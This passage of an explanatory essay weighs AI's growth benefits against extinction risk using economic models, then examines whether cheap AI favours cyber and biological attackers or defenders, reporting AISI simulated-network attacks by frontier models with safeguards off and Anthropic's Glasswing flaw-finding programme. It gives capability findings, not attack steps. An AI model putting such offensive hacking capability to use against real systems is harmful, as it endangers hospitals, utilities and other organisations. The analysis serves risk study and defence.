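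In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk that people take when they switch the AI on. He assumes the AI would immediately provide infinite consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, people should still refuse if the chance of extinction is above about 7%, and with a risk aversion of 3 the limit is 2.6%. The limits are this low partly because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so they would give up less than it seems by refusing. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

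Most estimates of risk aversion are above 1. At 1.5, a common middle value, the best choice in Jones's first model would be about eight years of AI, with an 8% chance of extinction, if the hazard rate were 1%. But economists estimate risk aversion from ordinary decisions about work, saving and insurance, none of which involves weighing a 55-fold rise in income against the survival of humanity. Growiec and Prettner also studied this trade-off in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and concluded that stronger safeguards are needed to balance AI's economic benefits against irreversible harm.

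### Longer lives

Jones found that longer lives can justify a large risk even when the well-being from each year of life has a ceiling. If AI cures diseases, people gain years of life, and the ceiling doesn't limit the value of having more years. He describes longer lives and extinction as "in the same units".

In Jones's example, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With a risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable chance of extinction rises from 4.9% to 29%. Most of that rise comes from the lower death rate rather than from higher consumption. Jones discounts future well-being by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and the chance of dying works like a further discount. Halving the death rate therefore cuts the total discount from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. That alone would justify a 25%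 risk, because a 75% chance of a future worth a third more has the same expected value as the original future without the risk.

Caring more about the future makes the result more extreme. When Jones reduced the discount rate until the total was 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, the acceptable risk rose above 90%, even at a risk aversion of 3. Without the medical benefit, the acceptable risk fell to between 1% and 3% at a risk aversion of 2 or 3. The 90% figure partly reflects a population that grows faster forever because fewer people die. Jones also tried a fixed number of births a year with no discounting, and found that doubling lifespans would then justify a risk of up to 50%.

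### The cost of delay

If AI could greatly extend lives, people who die waiting for it lose those extra years. Nick Bostrom, who proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, centers his analysis on this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He deliberately considers only people who are already alive.

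His first calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

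which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people alive today die in the meantime. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would lose as much expected life as it would save. The following table applies Bostrom's formula to a launch that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if it happened today.

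| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays are justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless if research is very slow and soon unnecessary if it is very fast. Bostrom adds that discounting later years of life usually favors a longer wait, while expecting a much better quality of life favors a shorter one. He also thinks that safety research would speed up once developers had the finished system to study. He summarizes the best plan in many of his scenarios as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely.

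The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. With that death rate, the best delay in the second row of the table would be about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%. The people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best delay is probably between 9.4 and 20 years.

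People may also value a very long life less than Bostrom assumes. He notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so he gives later years less weight, using a typical figure from health economics. But with that figure, a person would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years. Many people would presumably refuse that too, and a figure that reflected their refusal would lead to longer delays.

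The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's position. In *Full Speed Ahead*, he calls arguing for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65. At 58, he has fewer years left than the average person, so Bostrom's account implies that he should want an earlier launch than most people. His objection makes sense if he thinks the risk is very high or cares about more than his own lifespan.

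Bostrom doesn't claim that his calculations settle what governments should do. He warns that a pause could move development into secret or military programs, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, which could make AI advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. These are reasons to be careful about how and when to pause, and his model favors a pause in many cases.

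### Whether growth can lower the hazard

Jones's first model assumes that stopping is safe. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner challenge that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). A world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, stays at risk even if nobody invents anything new. Further progress might make humanity safer by providing better protection, or by making people rich enough to pay for it.

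The cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). A constant hazard rate of 1% a year adds up to 1 over a century, which gives the 37% chance of survival mentioned earlier. If the rate starts at 1% and falls by 5% a year, X never exceeds 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, so the chance of surviving for all time is about 82%.

Suppose the hazard rate falls because technology is improving. If progress were twice as fast, the rate would fall by 10% a year, X would be 0.1 and the chance of survival would rise to 90%. If progress were half as fast, the chance would drop to 67%. If progress stopped, the rate would stay at 1% and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Faster progress can help even if the danger rises before it falls, because people spend less time in the dangerous period.

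This example assumes that the hazard rate eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason it might, even if each new technology makes the world more dangerous. As people get richer, they value another dollar less and their lives more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The danger therefore rises while a society is poor and adopts risky technologies, then falls as it gets richer and restricts them or pays for protection.

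In the simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for all time. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump itself had more than about a 1.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would do more harm than good. Anyone who uses this result to justify rapid AI development must therefore show that the development adds very little risk of its own.

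The conclusion also depends on other conditions. In the second model, risk aversion must be above 1, or people never become willing to spend enough on safety to make long-term survival possible. Safety measures must also be effective enough that a society could reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all new wealth on protection.

Faster progress must also speed up protection, or it can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose new technology raises the hazard rate by 2% a year, while safety institutions working at their own pace lower it by 5%. The rate then falls by about 3% a year, and the chance of surviving for all time is about 72%. If technology advances three times as fast but the institutions don't speed up, the hazard rate rises by about 1% a year and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a similar example. This matters for AI because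 MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up far more than human decisions.

The result can also fail if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose humanity plans to run ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of destroying the world. The chance of surviving all ten is about 90%, whether they take ten years or a hundred, and the safest choice is not to run them. Running them faster increases the danger if it leaves people less time to learn from each one before starting the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can make faster progress safer even in some of these cases, but only if one precaution protects against many experiments. Testing wastewater for new viruses might do that, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

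Finally, governments have to act on people's growing demand for safety. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected to an early draft by Aschenbrenner. He argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear losing to their rivals, and could keep building them however rich they became. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

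The philosopher David Thorstad made a different objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he said the model made existential risk depend on consumption, although new technology seems to cause the most worrying risks. In the 2024 version, the hazard depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

The link between wealth and safety isn't necessarily a reason to speed up growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) agrees that richer societies "pivot to safety", but treats this as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that if Andreessen opposes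 such regulation, he can't rely on their reasons. The abstract of a December 2025 version says that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is usually above zero and could easily be high. Growing faster than that would again trade safety for consumption.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones's first paper left out the option of paying to make AI less dangerous, which he examined in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, this value could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. In a fuller model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even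 when he gives no weight to future generations.

One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who cite his figure, think it is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much work that also has other purposes. Even if actual spending were a hundred times his estimate, it would be only about a thirtieth of what Jones's lower figure implies for the United States alone.

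Jones's calculation depends on how much safety the money can buy. Spending the full $100,000 per person makes sense only if it removes the entire 1% risk, and removing half the risk would justify only half the spending. According to *Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, by the investment writer Joachim Klement, Jones's recommended spending is 5.9% of GDP in a case where it can remove only 20% of the risk, and 29.5% in a case that counts future generations. Extra money probably also reduces some dangers more than others. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones worries about both an AI-designed virus in the wrong hands and a superintelligent system that wipes people out. It is much clearer what to buy to protect against the virus than against the superintelligent system.

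Jones supports his estimate with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows that a country will make large sacrifices to prevent deaths, but it also suggests that $10 million per life overstates what people will pay. At that value, avoiding a 0.3% risk would be worth $30,000 per person, but 4% of GDP was only about $2,500 per person. The two amounts aren't fully comparable, because the restrictions prevented only some of the deaths and most of the people who died were old. Still, the pandemic better supports spending a few percent of GDP than spending everything the formula allows.

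### Who takes the gamble, and for whom

These models generally have a single decision-maker who weighs everybody's interests, but people have different amounts to gain and lose. Under Jones's formula with a risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a hazard rate of up to 4% a year in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to take the risk for this reason, and Bostrom similarly thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch. Both arguments assume that the benefits would reach these people. A worker who lost her job to AI and received none of the gains would still share the risk of extinction.

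The people who decide whether to deploy AGI may also have different incentives from everyone else. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. He concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, since safer methods could persuade such people to deploy. A race like the one Bostrom describes makes restraint even less attractive, because waiting hardly reduces the danger if a rival deploys anyway.

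Whether future people count can change the answer even more. Suppose a year's delay deprives 62 million living people of the chance of a much longer life, and an immediate launch might kill all 8 billion. If each lost life counts equally and only living people matter, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. If we also count the 130 billion people who would be born over the next thousand years at today's birth rate, a reduction of about 0.05 percentage points is enough. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyze the timing that would minimize existential risk but left it for future work. So someone who cares about future generations can't take his short delays as a recommendation.

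Even among living people, adding up expected years of life can hide how deaths and extra years are distributed. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would justify more caution. Bostrom's first calculation also ignores distribution. If superintelligence were certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would call that an improvement. In his later models, Bostrom gives less weight to very long lives and considers giving priority to the worst off.

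### Whether speed and danger come as a package

In Jones's first model, people can't have growth without danger, so their only choice is when to stop. In practice, they may be able to speed up some technologies and slow others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens could reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing all research. A government could likewise encourage AI that reads medical scans and delay AI agents that design more powerful AI.

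Relying on safer systems would avoid the dilemma only if they could provide most of the benefits. Jones suspects that AI is most likely to be dangerous when it could also raise living standards enormously, so a country that allowed only specialized medical tools might have to give up 10% growth. But his results suggest that the growth may be worth less than the longer lives. If ordinary research or specialized AI could lengthen lives as much, the strongest reason for accepting a large risk would disappear. Bostrom agrees that such medical progress would change his answer. If people became confident that medicine would slow aging by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive today could still expect to see it.

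## Whether cheap intelligence helps defenders more than attackers

Growth lowers the hazard rate only if protection keeps up with new dangers. Cheap AI supplies labor to both attackers and defenders, so more of it doesn't obviously favor either side. The outcome depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending at a given level of technology and spending, and on whether that balance changes when both sides have far more intelligence to use.

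### When both sides search harder

Earlier writers on war often treated the balance between offense and defense as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needed $3 million to defeat a $1 million defense, it would presumably need $6 million to defeat a $2 million one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an army can go around it, but a wall twice as long might keep the army out.

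They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program contains N security flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and the defenders fix everything they find. A flaw is useful to attackers only if the defenders have missed it, which happens with probability (N − D)/N. The attackers should therefore expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, the program has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard.

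| Flaws each side finds | Share of flaws the defenders miss | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both sides gives attackers more to use. Once defenders have found more than half, more searching by both sides leaves attackers with less. If there are ten flaws and defenders have found five, attackers must find two to expect one that defenders missed, but if defenders have found nine, attackers must find all ten. Attackers who search twice as hard as defenders do better for a while, with a peak of five usable flaws, but they too end up with none once defenders have found all ten.

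Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in any conflict where attackers can exploit gaps at first, but defenders can fully protect any single point and eventually cover every point. They doubt that defenders could ever cover every point against missiles. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. If each of ten missiles has a 10% chance of getting past the interceptors, one hits the ship on average, and that average rises to ten if both sides fire ten times as many.

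The software example also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. In the extreme case, both sides find the same five flaws and the attackers can use none of them.

### New flaws and slow patches

The program with ten flaws never changes, but programmers keep adding new code to real software, and some of it is faulty. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI tools to favor defenders decisively only if the tools can find most of the flaws in a system and do so faster than new ones arrive. Even after a flaw is found, somebody has to write a patch and users have to install it before they are protected.

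A simple extension of the model can include both problems. Suppose new code adds ten flaws a month, and attackers and defenders have the same constant chance per month of finding any given flaw. Attackers can use a flaw from the moment they find it until users install the patch. If each side takes s months on average to find a flaw, and users get the patch L months after the defenders find it, the number of flaws attackers can use at any one time settles at

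10 × (L + (s/2) × e^(−L/s))

| Average time to find a flaw | Instant patches | One-month patches | Three-month patches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 months | 50 | 55 | 67 |
| 1 month | 5 | 12 | 30 |
| 3 days | 0.5 | 10 | 30 |

If patches are instant, making both sides ten times faster at finding flaws leaves attackers with a tenth as many usable flaws. They still find half of the new flaws first, but can use them for less time. If patches take three months, the number can't fall below 30 however fast both sides search, because 30 new flaws arrive in the time it takes to deliver a patch. Only faster patching or better code will lower that minimum.

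The change from slow to fast searching can be more dangerous than either. If the average search suddenly drops from ten months to one while patches still take three, the number of usable flaws rises from 67 to about 118 over the next three months, as attackers find old flaws that nobody has patched yet, and then falls toward 30. Attackers gain first and defenders later, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but here the length of the dangerous period depends on how long patches take.

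The three-month assumption is consistent with an October 2026 finding by the credit rating company Moody's that organizations typically take that long to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting. Even well-resourced suppliers need time to release fixes. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), developers of the Linux operating system fixed a serious flaw in mid-October, but on October 31 two of its main distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still working on updates for their own versions.

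*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to "trailing-edge" organizations, which adopt new technology late. A small clinic with an old booking system, for example, might have one overworked technician to defend it against attackers who use this year's AI. The paper also cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to leave defenders with more software to protect, and more complicated software, but thinks it may also help them design systems with fewer flaws. The ten new flaws a month in the example could therefore rise to fifty or fall to two.

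### Speeding up defense first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants defenders to get better tools before attackers do. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* argues for speeding up technologies that protect people more than they threaten them, such as air filters that remove viruses and software that is harder to break into. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program inspired by the essay, according to 80,000 Hours.

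Buterin calls the approach d/acc. His 2025 update, republished by ChainCatcher as *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), describes it as decentralized and democratic as well as defensive. He wants protection that doesn't depend on a powerful central authority, which could itself become a threat. That requirement would rule out Bostrom's worldwide surveillance system but allow an air filter in every school.

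The update also proposes two responses in case AI advances too quickly for defensive technology, according to Coinlive's summary. The first is to make people who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. If liability proved insufficient, Buterin would turn to a "soft pause" built into industrial computing hardware, which could cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two while defenders prepared. Someone would have to control the pause, which is hard to reconcile with decentralization, although Buterin would require several international bodies to agree before the chips could keep running.

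A more basic difficulty is that many tools help both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI that helps an attacker find flaws quickly can also help a defender find and patch them first. It adds that the outcome depends partly on who gets access, who gets research funding and what standards apply. For example, a power company may not be able to use an AI security tool until someone has shown that it is reliable, whereas a criminal can use it immediately.

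Suppose that in the program with ten flaws each side can find two, so attackers can use 1.6. If defenders alone get a tool that raises their total to eight, that number falls to 0.4. If attackers then steal the tool and also find eight, it returns to 1.6. But a weaker tool that raised both sides to five would leave attackers with 2.5. A tool that serves both sides can therefore be worth building even if it eventually leaks, as long as it is good enough and defenders use it first.

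Other technologies are easier to classify as defensive, because it is hard to attack anyone with an air filter or a system that installs updates automatically. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking how to push the balance further toward defense is more useful than asking which side it favors. This is sensible advice for someone choosing what to fund, but someone deciding whether to release a powerful model still needs to know how much harm attackers could do with it.

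### What AI attackers can do to a simulated network

Britain's AISI runs its simulated attacks on mock company networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 20-hour attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

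In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were small and weakly protected. Nobody was defending them, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how the models would do against a competent security team.

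AISI then built a harder network with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run took 43 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

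AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. The NCSC still advised organizations to fix flaws within hours, not days.

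The tests are good evidence that AI attackers are improving and getting cheaper, but they measure only attack, not defense. A network's owner could pay the same $168 to have an AI system attack it, then fix the weaknesses the system found. Nobody has run the AISI test on a network whose owner had the chance to do this first.

### A model for defenders first

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, in a program called Project Glasswing. The program resembles the invented example of a model restricted to approved users. It provides some evidence about that example's assumption that maintainers would use the extra months to fix flaws.

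The model found flaws far faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code and often rely on volunteers to maintain it. The model rated 6,202 of these flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

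In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details outsiders needed to check its claims. Anthropic had explained that most patches were still to come, since researchers normally give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. It also said it was probably undercounting patches, because maintainers don't always announce them.

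Waiting hasn't helped as much as that explanation would suggest. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been checking Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he had found only 217 by November. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings by then, so fewer than 1% had a public fix, but most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 distinct flaws in the ledger that had reached them.

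Both numbers are uncertain. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, about twice as many as its ledger. There are also fewer real dangers than findings. Among the flaws for which the ledger gives ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 92% as serious and the maintainers only 51%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 didn't describe security flaws. Sorting out such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

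Companies with paid staff fix their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. According to Hackaday, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 update, compared with roughly 100 in an ordinary month before AI tools, and credited AI for the increase. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says that Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That total comes from a survey of some of the partners, and there is no matching total for repairs.

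So far attackers have used very few of these flaws. Microsoft had listed over 4,000 in 2026 by October, but the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws that year to its catalog of flaws under active attack. This is encouraging, although the catalog can't include attacks that nobody has noticed. Attackers may also catch up. In mid-October, an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 working ways for someone with limited access to a Linux computer to take full control of it, at a cost of about $1,300 each. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to Linux developers, but a criminal with an equivalent model could exploit them instead.

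Defenders also had less of a head start than the restriction suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that by June skeptics were pointing out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leaders. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three levels of access, which it grants to security professionals according to their work. The least restricted level is for organizations that test systems such as power grids, and the US government helps vet these organizations. This is defensive acceleration, but not really the decentralized kind that Buterin wants.

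OpenAI restricted particular functions instead of a whole model. On September 1, 2026, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full abilities. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and said it planned to loosen the limits for more defenders. This approach lets many more people use the model for other work, but it depends on safeguards that can distinguish attackers from defenders, even though both often ask for the same thing. AISI ran its December test with the safeguards off, so the results can't show how well they make that distinction.

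### A laboratory trial with beginners

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research. Nobody has counted the biological "flaws" found and fixed, but experiments have tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. They attempted tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

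These percentages represent four people out of 77 in the AI group and five out of 76 in the other, so one more success in the AI group would have nearly erased the difference. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval in which AI could have cut the success rate by almost four fifths or nearly tripled it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

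The trial is good evidence that chatbots in the summer of 2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. Almost everyone failed with or without AI, probably because written advice is a poor substitute for practice. But nearly tripling a small success rate would matter a great deal if many people tried. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills, or how much newer models help anyone. The hacking results changed a great deal between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and biological skills might too.

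### Why a vaccine takes longer than a patch

Researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus around January 10, 2020, and Moderna had settled on the design of its vaccine by January 13. Britain began giving the public the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 8. Design took a few days out of about 11 months, so an AI system that designed a perfect vaccine in a minute would have saved less than a week.

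Most of the other steps involve people or physical goods. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial in late July and had to wait until November for enough participants to catch the virus. Factories then had to make billions of doses. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI might help to select trial sites or run factories more efficiently, but it can't speed up an immune response or make anyone accept an injection.

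Governments and vaccine developers have set a goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be a great improvement, but an outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 16,000-fold in those 14 weeks. If doctors detected it at 100 infections, it would reach about 1.6 million by the time the vaccine was ready, unless something else slowed it. Detecting the same outbreak three weeks earlier, at about 12 infections, would reduce that to about 200,000. The virus behind COVID-19 had probably been infecting people for several weeks before Chinese doctors recognized a new disease in late December 2019.

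An attacker also has to work with slow biological materials and may fail, as most of the beginners did. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, because the virus then copies itself, while every dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured. Defenders therefore gain most from precautions in place before anyone knows which virus is coming, such as stored masks, cleaner indoor air, routine wastewater testing and screening of DNA orders. AI could help with the screening almost immediately, but the masks and air filters still have to be made.

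### Where defense can move as fast as attack

Defense works best where one organization writes the software and can update every copy of it. In October 2026, a researcher showed that an Indian company had generated insecure secret keys, which it used to vouch for websites. Hackaday reports that Chrome blocked the keys within two hours and Firefox within three. In systems like these, cheap AI will probably favor defenders, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict for high levels of investment. Other programs that relied on the same keys may take much longer to update.

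Hospitals, factories and power grids can't always install a patch the day it arrives, because they may have to test it on old equipment or wait until they can safely shut something down. For them, cheap AI could favor attackers for years, even while browsers become safer. The NCSC recommends taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, but a hospital may have to buy a new scanner before it can disconnect the old one. Pandemic defense is slower still because it depends on factories, trials and public cooperation, so AI may improve an attacker's chances before it improves the response.

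Better measurements could show whether the balance is shifting in each of these areas. For software, the most useful measurement would be the time between discovering a flaw and installing a patch. It should be reported separately for the slowest tenth of organizations, since an average can hide slow patching at the clinics and small utilities that attackers would target. AISI could also repeat its tests with AI systems defending the network on the same budget as the attackers.

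Duplicate reports could help show how many flaws remain. If two teams search independently and each finds 100 flaws, an overlap of 50 suggests a total of about 200, while an overlap of five suggests about 2,000. In Anthropic's ledger, the number of duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,654 in November. This might mean searchers are beginning to run out of new flaws, but it might also mean that they use similar AI models and miss the same ones, or that Anthropic changed how it keeps records. Separate teams using different tools would have to search the same programs to find out.

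For biology, a trial with current models would need about 640 beginners, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. Governments could measure defense with unannounced drills that record how many days pass between a simulated first infection and its detection, and how many more pass before a factory could start making doses.

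## Whether warnings have brought on the dangers they describe

Drills and trials can show how well prepared defenders are, but not whether talking about dangers has made the dangers worse. For that we have to look at past warnings and ask what each warning was, how people responded, what happened next, and what would probably have happened without it. We can answer the first three questions from records. The fourth is Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the answer is always a judgment, because nobody can rerun history without the warning.

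### Companies founded by worried people

Critics' best example is the founding of three leading AI laboratories. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and the next year he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind, developed it first. They and others founded OpenAI in December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, by most accounts partly over safety, and started Anthropic.

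Many of these warnings trace back to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find money when few investors took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about the benefits of AI, Rudolf and Florence compare this kind of effect to the myth of Oedipus. A prophecy said that Oedipus would kill his father, so his father ordered the baby's death. The child survived, grew up elsewhere and later killed his father on the road without knowing who he was.

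Altman's remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because he may have been teasing a critic as much as making a historical claim. Yudkowsky's early message was also quite hopeful. Rudolf and Florence point out that he and others first discussed these ideas on a mailing list whose members wanted to bring about an intelligence explosion and colonize the universe. DeepMind's slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Some founders and investors may have been drawn to AI by its promised benefits and would have entered the field without the warnings.

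AI research would certainly have continued without the warnings. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that large companies began to invest, and in 2017 Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. Neither advance depended on fear of extinction. But Google kept its best chatbots from the general public until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the whole industry then sped up its work. Without OpenAI, AI might have reached its present level a few years later.

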